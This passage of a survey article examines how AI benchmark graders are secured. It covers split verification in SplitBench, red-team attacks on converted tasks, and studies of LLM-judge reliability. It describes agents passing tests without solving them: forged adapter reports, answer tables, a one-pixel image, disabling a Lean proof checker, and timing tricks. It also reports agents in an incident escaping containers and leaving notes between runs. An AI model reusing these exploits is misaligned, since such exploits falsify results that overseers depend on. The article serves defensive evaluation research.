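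In the test environment, a small program called the adapter runs `"abcdef"[::2]` through the agent's interpreter and reports the result. For a correct submission, it reports a string with the value "ace". The adapter contains no expected values and doesn't check whether the result is right.

The second function, `judge`, compares this report with the Oracle's record. It checks that the number of results matches the number of expressions, then checks each result's type and value. Some expressions, such as a slice with a step of 0, should produce an error, and `judge` checks that the error message begins with the expected words. The submission passes the task only if it passes every case.

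Suppose the submitted code takes over the adapter and reports that all tests passed. The report fails because `judge` checks for values. To pass, a forged report would have to contain "ace" and the correct result for every other expression, and the code first receives the expressions in an environment that has no network connection and that SplitBench is about to delete. Houlamy and colleagues argue that, for a well-tested task, producing those values means solving the task. The argument is convincing for 109 varied expressions, since a working slice function is probably the easiest way to get them all right. It is much weaker for a task that checks a single easily guessed number.

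A conversion rule forbids the Oracle from calculating an expected value from anything the submission reported. Otherwise, if the correct output depended on a setting of the test environment and the Oracle took that setting from the adapter's report, a submission could invent a setting and return results consistent with it.

Houlamy and colleagues allow one exception to comparing values. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that the agent hasn't broken existing features. Converting them all would take a lot of work, so SplitBench accepts the original test runner's report for these tests. A submission can forge that report, but it still has to return the right values in the tests of the new feature. A submission that added slices correctly but broke something else could therefore pass by forging the report.

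Some tasks don't need an adapter. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the expected ones. SplitBench calls this a passive check, which never runs code from the submission.

### Handling hostile output

Keeping the answers elsewhere protects them from the submitted code, but the scorer still has to read what that code returns. SplitBench requires the adapter's report to be a single value in JSON, a standard data format, with a maximum size and a fixed set of fields, each with its own limit. The report does not name its test case. SplitBench identifies the case from the environment that produced the report, so a submission can't pass off the output of an easy case as the output of a hard one.

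An output limit that raises an error is safer than one that silently truncates. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output by default and still treat the command as successful. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this can leave structured data incomplete without raising an error. A scorer that searches a log for failures could also miss them if the submission printed enough text afterwards. Inspect's file-reading function raises an error above its limit of 100 MB, so the institute suggests writing large outputs to a file.

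In one early conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number in the report, so even a small, correctly formatted report with a huge number in it could have exhausted the evaluation machine's memory. SplitBench now runs every Oracle in its own process with limits on time and memory. It also restricts the Oracle's code to libraries that only perform calculations, which guards against mistakes by the author.

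If the adapter crashes, runs out of time or returns a malformed report, the submission fails the case. Inspect, by contrast, removes an item from the average when the scoring code crashes. In SplitBench the submission controls everything in the test environment, so excluding crashes would let it raise its score by deliberately crashing on cases it would probably fail. An attempt has no verdict only if the infrastructure breaks, for example because a container won't start.

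SplitBench stores the evidence from each case, and `judge` always returns the same verdict on the same evidence. Anyone with the stored evidence and the hidden data can therefore recompute a disputed score without running the agent again. The agent receives no feedback from grading, because SplitBench sends results only to the operator.

### Why the grading code can be public

A benchmark's grading code often becomes public because its authors release it or other researchers need it to reproduce the results. A later model may then see the code during training. SplitBench should still work if that happens.

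For ABS, an agent that reads the Oracle's 259 lines of code learns that `judge` will compare types, values and error messages, but not what the expected values are, because the author has to store them in a data file rather than in the code. The agent can also read the adapter and work out how to take it over, but a forged report still needs the right values. Publishing the code also lets other people look for mistakes in it.

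The seed, a number that determines every random choice, matters for tasks whose tests use random inputs. Suppose a task asks for a sorting program, and `plan` uses the seed to generate random lists for testing it. An agent that knew both the code and the seed could run `plan` itself and store the sorted lists in advance. If the operator chooses a new seed for each run and keeps it secret, the agent can't predict the lists. The ABS task uses the same expressions every time, so the seed doesn't affect it.

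Hiding data offers little protection if it was published before SplitBench hid it. The original tests of both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are public, so an agent could reproduce "ace" from its training data. A benchmark that needs to prevent this has to use unpublished test inputs.

### Network rules

With unrestricted internet access, an agent can download a published solution, and submitted code can send the test inputs to someone else. SplitBench gives the test environment no network access. The task environment has at most two connections to the outside, through components the agent doesn't control.

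The first is a relay to the company that hosts the model. The relay adds the account credentials itself, so the agent never has a key that it could use elsewhere. By default, it forwards only requests for the model to generate output. This blocks other services that some providers offer, such as file storage, which one run could use to leave notes for another, and web search, which would let the agent reach sites that the task doesn't allow.

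The second is a proxy that connects the agent to allowed domains, such as a site for downloading software packages. Tasks that don't need domains have no proxy. The proxy refuses a connection if an allowed name leads to an internal address, or if the encrypted connection names a different host. Firewall rules also prevent the relay and the proxy from reaching the machine that runs SplitBench, in case an agent takes control of them.

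Other frameworks leave more of this to the author. Harbor lets the author choose full network access, no access or a list of allowed hosts. Inspect blocks the network in the Docker configuration it generates, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, so the container has internet access unless the author repeats the network setting. The setting covers only programs inside the container, so the agent can still use Inspect's web search tool, which runs outside it.

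A list of allowed domains can't control what an agent does on those sites. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions through flaws in Artifactory, a package server they were allowed to use. Agents had earlier used the server's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that SplitBench's proxy would not have prevented either, because it controls where a connection goes but can't inspect what it carries.

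### Other systems that compare outputs outside

MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark by Adamczewski and colleagues, also compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code, according to Houlamy and colleagues. The agent has to rebuild a program by studying the original's behavior. The scorer can then give the rebuilt program an input and check whether its output matches the reference.

Separation is easier in MirrorCode because all its tasks have the same form, with an input, a program and an expected output. SplitBench has to handle tests written for other benchmarks, and these tests often mix all three. Separating them for the ABS task required an adapter of about 300 lines as well as the Oracle. This extra work lets existing benchmarks keep their tasks and tests, whereas MirrorCode's approach suits new benchmarks, where tasks can be chosen to have the right form.

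The same idea works for scientific software. In *LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent builds programs for tasks such as finding functional signals in DNA sequences. The agent delivers each program with a standard starting script. A separate host runs the program on inputs the agent has not received, collects a file of predictions and scores them against labels it never passes to the program.

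The host also gives each input a new identifier and rearranges its fields, so a program can't look up stored answers by identifier or position. These measures don't change the scientific content of the inputs. The agent can download public datasets while it builds the program, and Wu and colleagues note that their boundary doesn't guarantee that those datasets exclude the test samples.

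## How well does full separation work, and what does it leave unsolved?

Houlamy and colleagues tested SplitBench on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) and DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks). They converted the tasks to split verification, compared SplitBench's verdicts with the original graders' verdicts, and then had a capable agent attack the converted tasks.

### Converting existing benchmarks

To convert a task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote its grading, a second looked for ways to break it, and they repeated this until the second approved. The main rule was to keep every original test and assertion and change only how they were run.

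Each conversion then had to pass a trial in which both graders scored the same prepared submissions. The benchmark's own solution had to pass, an unchanged environment had to fail, and plausible but wrong programs had to get the same verdict from both graders. Attacks that tampered with the grading had to fail under SplitBench.

The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, 68 from Terminal-Bench and 112 from DeepSWE. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices, and all 180 would have cost about $3,000. These figures leave out the coordinating agents and the rework that followed changes to the conversion rules. The reviewing agents found problems in 173 of the conversions before approving them, including security problems in 67, so skipping review would have cost less but produced much worse results.

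The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 prepared attacks, which shows how easy they are to exploit. In one task, where the agent has to fix a vulnerable library, an attack passed by deleting the vulnerable file. SplitBench accepted none of the attacks, but this is weaker evidence that it resists them, because the converting agents wrote the attacks and a conversion was accepted only if it rejected all of its own.

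Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 need something that SplitBench doesn't support. Five need special privileges or system paths, four have a speed target, three require a running process such as a server, and two produce work outside the directories that SplitBench can copy. SplitBench transfers files, so it can't transfer a running server. Its design also assumes that the submission controls the whole test environment, which means the submission could falsify a speed measurement. The other eight did not convert for reasons such as their size or a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

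### Agreement with the original graders

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted every converted task twice under SplitBench and twice under the original grader. The researchers then gave a copy of each attempt's files to the other grader. They left out five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy doesn't include, such as a running server. On the remaining tasks, the graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%).

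The 18 disagreements had three causes:

- In twelve, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran whatever test files the agent had left, while SplitBench used the official ones.
- In five, all on one DeepSWE task, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed.
- In one, parts of the agent's program ran in an unpredictable order, so the same files could pass on one run and fail on the next.

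None of these disagreements came from a conversion error, but the 98.7% figure excludes one such error. SplitBench rejected seven of GPT-6.1 Sol's submissions without grading them because they contained symbolic links, which two of the conversions should have allowed. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%.

The converted tasks were about as hard as the originals. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 142 both times under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's drop may come from SplitBench's tighter rules, which turn off the model provider's web search, but the runs also vary by chance.

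### Attacks by an agent that knows the grading code

In the adversarial test, Claude Opus 5.5 had to get a pass on each task without solving it, with one attempt at each level of knowledge. At the limited level, it had the task and a description of SplitBench. At the full level, it could also read the task's adapter, the other files used in the test environment and the Oracle's code, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before it had built anything, leaving 307.

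| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 | 307 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 | 243 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| – weak original tests | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| – public answers only | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| – faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| – conversion error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| – flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The twelve passes in the second category relied on answers that the attacker remembered from training or found online. Houlamy and colleagues treat these passes as out of scope because both benchmarks are public, but such passes would inflate a real score just as much.

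The two conversion errors were simple. In the chessboard task, a comment in the Oracle's code gave the winning moves, and the attacker read it. In another task, the conversion never graded the server that the agent was supposed to set up. The reviewing agents had approved both conversions. Houlamy and colleagues advise benchmark authors to run a similar attack campaign or have a person check every conversion.

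The zero in the last row covers only part of the framework. The researchers told the attacker not to escape its container, escalate its privileges or attack the relay and proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the relay and proxy code and the container settings separately. The result is good evidence about how SplitBench handles submissions and reports, but not about whether an agent could break out. It also comes from only one model, with a single attempt at each level.

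The same attacker also made 360 attempts on the original benchmarks, and the safeguards stopped 264 of them. Of the other 96, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The two pass rates are not comparable because the safeguards stopped so many attempts, and an attack designed for one grader will often fail on another anyway.

### A secure scorer can run an inadequate test

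Weak tests caused 47 of the 64 passes. In Terminal-Bench's count-dataset-tokens task, the agent has to count the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. One attempt passed by writing every number below ten million.

The attacker did not know the right number and did not interfere with the comparison, so better isolation would not have helped. The scorer was secure, in that a submission could affect the verdict only through its results, but the test was inadequate because work that did not meet the task's requirements could still pass. Rejecting any file with more than one number in it would have stopped this attack.

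In the polyglot-c-py task, SplitBench's separate environments stop the Python version from tampering with the C version. But the tests use only three fixed inputs, so an attacker with full knowledge passed with a table of the three answers. In two image-rendering tasks, a one-pixel image passed the similarity measure in place of the full picture.

The 47 passes came from 34 tasks, 29 in Terminal-Bench and 5 in DeepSWE. When the researchers ran the original graders on the same files, 40 of the 47 also passed, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

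DeepSWE's tests look much better by this count, but the attackers were trying to avoid doing the task. A test can also be too weak to catch an honest attempt that is partly wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for such cases among submissions that had already passed. An AI agent compared each submission with the task's instructions and wrote new tests for requirements that it seemed to violate. A test counted against a submission only if it met three conditions:

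- it checked something that the instructions required;
- the reference solution passed it;
- the submission failed it.

A second agent then checked the test against the instructions alone, to avoid penalising a submission merely for differing from the reference solution.

One example is the ABS slicing task. A correct interpreter reverses the array when it runs `a[::-1] = a`. One submission wrote new values into the array while still reading the old ones from it, which would turn [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The official tests missed this because they only assign values from a separate array. SplitBench would miss it too, since its conversion keeps those tests.

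Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the 2,848 DeepSWE submissions that had passed, which lowered the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. Across five benchmarks they rejected 34.4%, with a low of 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A single missed requirement was enough for rejection, and many of the rejected submissions were presumably close to correct, so these figures are not rates of cheating.

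The exact figures also depend on how strictly one reads the instructions. On three of the benchmarks, a cheaper version of the audit that reused tests across submissions to the same task rejected 1,863 submissions, while the full audit rejected 1,265. Only about half of the cheaper version's rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to instructions that left a requirement unclear.

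*SWE-ABS* (2026) used a different method and reported a higher figure for SWE-bench Verified. It strengthened the benchmark's tests and rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from different agents, and Yao and colleagues argue that tests built this way can penalise choices that the instructions leave open. The two studies give different estimates of how many passes are wrong, but both found wrong passes even though developers had screened the benchmark's tasks.

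### Correct results from the wrong program

The three faked implementations expose a weakness in the argument that forging a report requires solving the task. One DeepSWE task was to add rolling-window statistics to a library called narwhals. The submission forwarded the test's requests to pandas, another library that already calculates these statistics. The values were correct, but the submission had not added the feature.

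Another submission left a vulnerable library unfixed. The task was to make the library reject header values containing line breaks, but the submission instead replaced the adapter's function with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection. The third submission wrote the adapter's report itself. The attacker could work out that task's expected results, such as an error or a blocked call, from the instructions and the Oracle's code.

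Hidden values therefore protect a task only if the requested feature is the easiest way to produce them. The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the attackers had written them for SplitBench's adapter. Code running inside an original test program could report a pass without producing any correct values. A person reading the transcript or the submitted code could spot all three fakes, but the Oracle receives only the results.

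SplitBench's exception for regression tests, which lets a submission forge their results, applies to 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions.

### How much a separate container achieves

Full separation takes more work than moving the grader to its own container, so evaluators need to know how much the simpler step achieves. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 419 exploit episodes from 178 tasks in three agent benchmarks. Reviewers had confirmed at least one exploit in every task. The study assessed whether each of six common protections would have made the route the agent used impossible.

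Running the verifier in a separate environment would have removed the exploit routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks for each of four problems:

- the agent reads protected information;
- the agent changes something the grader relies on;
- undeclared material reaches the grader;
- the score comes from a source that the agent controls.

Measures that take less work than full separation can provide some of this protection. Hiding the verifier's files until grading would have prevented most of the leaks of protected information, and giving the agent an unprivileged account would have prevented about half.

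None of the six protections helped when a grader treated a crash or malformed output as a pass, or when its criteria accepted the wrong work. SplitBench counts a crash as a failed test case, but weak criteria remain a problem.

Zheng and colleagues describe two exploits that succeeded even though the verifier was isolated. In one, the agent had to write a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and submitted source code that turned off part of the proof checker. In the other, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden labels from the benchmark's public repository and submitted them in the required format.

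The 82–95% figure is an estimate based on which known routes the protections would close. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the protections in place, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did test new attacks. They moved the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate containers, then had GPT-5.6 Luna attack and repair each one for up to 15 rounds. Every repair had to let known legitimate solutions pass. Stronger models then made three attempts on each task. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful:

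| Share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded | Original | Separate container | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| With the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

A separate container more than halved the success rate of an attacker that couldn't read the verifier's code, but made almost no difference to one that could. The repairs helped in both cases. When the models could read the code, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in 49.3% of attempts after the repairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2%.

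One bug-fix task in the astronomy library Astropy shows why the repairs took so many rounds. The attacker replaced the function that compared results with one that did nothing. The repairing agent wrote its own comparison function, and the next attack overwrote that. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The final version withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts, but each repair had dealt with a particular trick, and the submitted code still ran alongside the checks.

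Repairs can also make a grader reject good work. After the full process, 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts succeeded, compared with 93.1% before it. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks on repairs, the success rate of attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts also fell, to 71.2%.

The researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the 63.1% is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. It also can't be compared directly with the 25% of full-knowledge attacks that passed under SplitBench, because the models, tasks and rules for the attacker all differed. Zeng and colleagues' attacker could also read any expected answers written into the test code, whereas SplitBench's attacker could not read the hidden data. Measuring the benefit of split verification would require running the same attacker against both designs on the same tasks.

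Zeng and colleagues also tested the speed targets that SplitBench excludes. In KernelBench, the agent writes programs for graphics processors (GPUs) that must run faster than a reference. Even with a timer outside the submitted program's process and several rounds of repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attacks when it could read the verifier's code. In one case, it moved the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not count it.

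### Trust in the container

SplitBench runs submitted code in Docker containers, and all of its protections depend on the code staying inside. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to act outside a container and gain full control of the machine. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that the same exploit would defeat every boundary in SplitBench. Installing security updates promptly or replacing the containers with lightweight virtual machines would reduce this risk.

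The risk is greatest in cybersecurity evaluations, which test the skills an agent would need to escape. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target inside it, or the agent may find the environment easier to attack. They suggest spending a set budget, such as $10,000, on agents that try to break the environment, and treating it as secure enough if the agents fail. SplitBench's containers have not been tested this way, because its attackers were instructed not to try to escape.

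## What does the scorer need to see?

SplitBench compares results with stored values, but summaries, essays and proofs usually need a judge. The verdict then depends heavily on what the evaluator puts in the judge's prompt.

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply flagged no error in any of three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

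The passages are the source material. The table lists them alongside the other inputs a judge might receive, including a reference and a rubric that an evaluator could have written for this question.

| Input | In this example | What the judge can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What is the average cost of adding a second floor?" | Whether the reply addresses the request |
| Source material | The three retrieved passages | Whether the reply agrees with the documents it had to respect |
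| Reference | "$100 to $300 per square foot" | Whether the reply matches a known correct answer |
| Rubric | "Must give a price range; fails if it reports available information as missing" | Which omissions and faults matter |

Other inputs, such as an earlier grader's score, may sway a judge without helping it check the work.

In reference-based judging, the judge decides whether the submission is correct according to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) calls this the standard procedure for question answering, although some judges override a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. In reference-free judging, the judge has no reference answer and must base its verdict on something else.

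### Judging without a reference

To grade the answer 40.8 to "What is 17% of 240?" without a reference, a judge has to do the calculation itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this idea. The judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability *c*, and compares the submission with it. In the simplest version, the judge accepts only submissions that match its own answer:

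P(accept a correct submission) = *c*

P(accept a wrong submission) = (1 − *c*) × *m*

*m* is the chance that a judge with a wrong answer has the same wrong answer as the submission. If *c* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.1, the judge rejects 30% of correct submissions and accepts 3% of wrong ones. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the solver has a higher *m* and accepts more wrong answers. This model applies only to questions with a single answer, and only when the judge has no rubric or outside evidence.

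Even a strong judge can grade badly when it has no way of finding the answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, it graded 99.4% of them correctly and rejected 2.3% of the correct answers. Without the key, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it could not verify the statistics.

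However, judges do not simply solve the task again, and one that knows enough to answer a question may still accept a plausible wrong answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured whether 11 models judged an answer better when they could answer the question themselves. After allowing for whether the submitted answer was right, the relationship was weak in 25 of the 33 reported combinations of model and dataset, and strong in none. The judges also called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge.

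### What a correct reference adds

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how far a reference answer makes up for gaps in a judge's knowledge. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark, and the other 160 were new and covered business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

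Five of the models then acted as judges. In single grading, the judge marked one answer as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it received one correct and one incorrect answer and had to choose between them. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

The study reports agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

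κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed rate of agreement is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a judge and the analysts agree on 80% of answers when chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. GPT-4o's results depended on whether it had answered the question correctly itself:

| GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts (κ) | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
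| Single grading, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single grading, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise grading, questions it got right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise grading, questions it got wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o knew the answer to a question, it judged nearly as well with its own reference as with a human-written one. When it did not, it judged poorly unless it had the human-written reference. The overall kappa of 0.64 for pairwise grading with its own references does not reflect this difference, because GPT-4o had answered most of the questions correctly. An evaluator who checks only a judge's average performance could therefore miss that it fails on the hardest questions.

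A good reference can matter more than a good judge. In single grading, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In pairwise grading, however, GPT-4o led 0.64 to 0.56.

The human-written references helped because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, human-written references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's checked answers gave 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. With no reference, kappa was 0.46. A reference containing a deliberate error lowered kappa to 0.21, but one taken from an unrelated question did no harm. An evaluator can therefore let a model draft the references, but someone has to check them. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

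The analysts also had the human-written references while marking, so judges given the same references could agree with them more easily. This is a minor problem if the references are right. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models could answer more of these questions unaided, but a benchmark that is hard for them is also hard for current judges.

A correct reference may still leave out other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore much stronger evidence that an answer was right than a mismatch was that it was wrong. Giving judges retrieved facts raised their average scores on 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong, from 0.29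 to 0.34 with only the references to between 0.65 and 0.78.

### What the source material adds

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets to measure what a judge gains from seeing the source material. They ran the same judge with and without this material and kept the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. Their main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone)

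A judge that flags everything catches every fault but leaves no sound item alone, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The clearest test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Seeing the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash.

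The low scores without the document are unsurprising because the labels depend on its contents. The more useful finding is that a stronger judge did not make up for the missing document. The study tested only three judges, so this may not hold for every model.

The source did not always help much. On long summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations from English in two language pairs, it reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

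Other experiments in the study varied how much of the source the judge saw, and in what form:

- The three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text. With only these, the judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but it raised slightly more false complaints.
- A source belonging to a different question raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The correct source lowered them to 7.5.
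- Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of real errors.

In an experiment that included or withheld each input separately, the source accounted for the whole increase in errors found. A list of requirements, which works like a rubric, removed the most false complaints. Showing the question helped with neither. On a different dataset of short factual questions, the judge without the source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

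The counts of errors found in these experiments depend on how a small model decides whether a complaint refers to a marked error. On one dataset, a stricter matching rule removed the benefit of the source. The results for the 1,100 claims do not have this weakness because they use the human labels directly.

### A reference beside the source

Many evaluators already have a reference for each item, and adding it to the source looks harmless. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries, where the judge had to flag sentences that the article did not support:

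| The judge saw the summary and | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| a reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| the article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| the article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference summary more than doubled the share of correct sentences it flagged, even though it still had the article. A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries. If an article reports the cost and the date of a new bridge, the reference might mention only the cost. A submission that gives the date is correct, but a judge that compares it with the reference finds no support for the date. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this explanation.

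On factual questions with one correct answer, the reference helped the judge. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference, 0.852 with the source alone and 0.919 with the reference alone. Giving it both raised accuracy by about 0.05 over the source alone. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct submission usually repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

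References can still help on open-ended tasks when the judge is choosing the better of two responses. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 judges and references written by GPT-4o. With clear instructions on how to use the reference, the judges agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% without a reference. Agreement also rose on the summarisation tasks, from 71.0% to 74.5%. An example of good work can help a judge choose between two summaries, but it is poor evidence of whether a particular sentence is true.

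The wording of the prompt matters too. A simpler prompt with the same GPT-4o references reached only 74.0% in Shi and colleagues' tests. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, a prompt that asked for a direct verdict with a reference did at least as well as one without a reference. A prompt that asked the judge to reason step by step with the reference did worse than both.

### Acting on a judge's reports

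Developers often feed a judge's complaints back to the model so that it can revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and used a separate automatic checker to measure the results:

| Share correct | Instruction following | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After reports from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
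| After reports from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After being told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After reports from the checker itself | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instruction following and arithmetic, the "source" was the task itself, so the judge without it saw only the response. Its false complaints led the model to change work that was already right. On instruction following, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 with that judge's feedback, but fixed 98 and broke 56 when told only to revise. In a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds of feedback.

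Most deployed judges would know something about the task, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements. Revisions based on this judge's reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, reports written without the source again lowered all three scores, though the drop in arithmetic could be chance. Reports written with the source raised all three by 6 to 16 points. The source is therefore necessary for useful feedback but may not be enough, since Gemini's reports on arithmetic did not help even when it was given the problem. If an evaluation never returns the judge's report to the solver, the report can't make the solver's answers worse, but false complaints would still lower the solver's score.

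Kumar and colleagues wrote down precise predictions before running their planned experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the criteria they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failures were numerical predictions from control theory, which inspired the study. The main contrasts held, including the benefit of the source, the harm from a reference summary and the damage from uninformed feedback on instruction following. The finding that references help on factual questions came from a later, exploratory experiment.

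### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

References and rubrics also make judges more consistent with one another. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the essay, the official grading regulation (the rubric) and a model answer (the reference).

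The researchers then removed inputs from three of the judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Graders and inputs | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|
| Three judges, all inputs | 0.77 |
| Three judges, no grading regulation | 0.57 |
| Three judges, no model answer | 0.47 |
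| Three examiners, all inputs | 0.36 |

The judges agreed with one another more than the examiners did, but this does not make them better graders. Most of the difference came from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these essays 1 or 2 marks out of 10 because of the omission, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation does not specify which approach is right. Without these three essays, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the judges.

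On the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 judges scored close to the two more generous examiners on average, and none consistently reproduced the strict reading. A benchmark that used only language models would have shown fairly consistent marks and hidden a real dispute about the rules. If the strict examiner were right, most of the judges would be too generous. Judges can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is evidence of accuracy only if an independent standard supports it.

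Fifteen essays are too few for precise figures. Even so, the rubric's writers should decide in advance how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, since adding more judges would not settle that in this case.

### Grading proofs that take another route

A mathematical proof can be correct without resembling the reference. For example, a proof by contradiction may share hardly a line with a reference proof of the same result by induction. An evaluator can tell the judge this in the prompt. The grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) includes a reference solution and a note that a different valid method is not an error.

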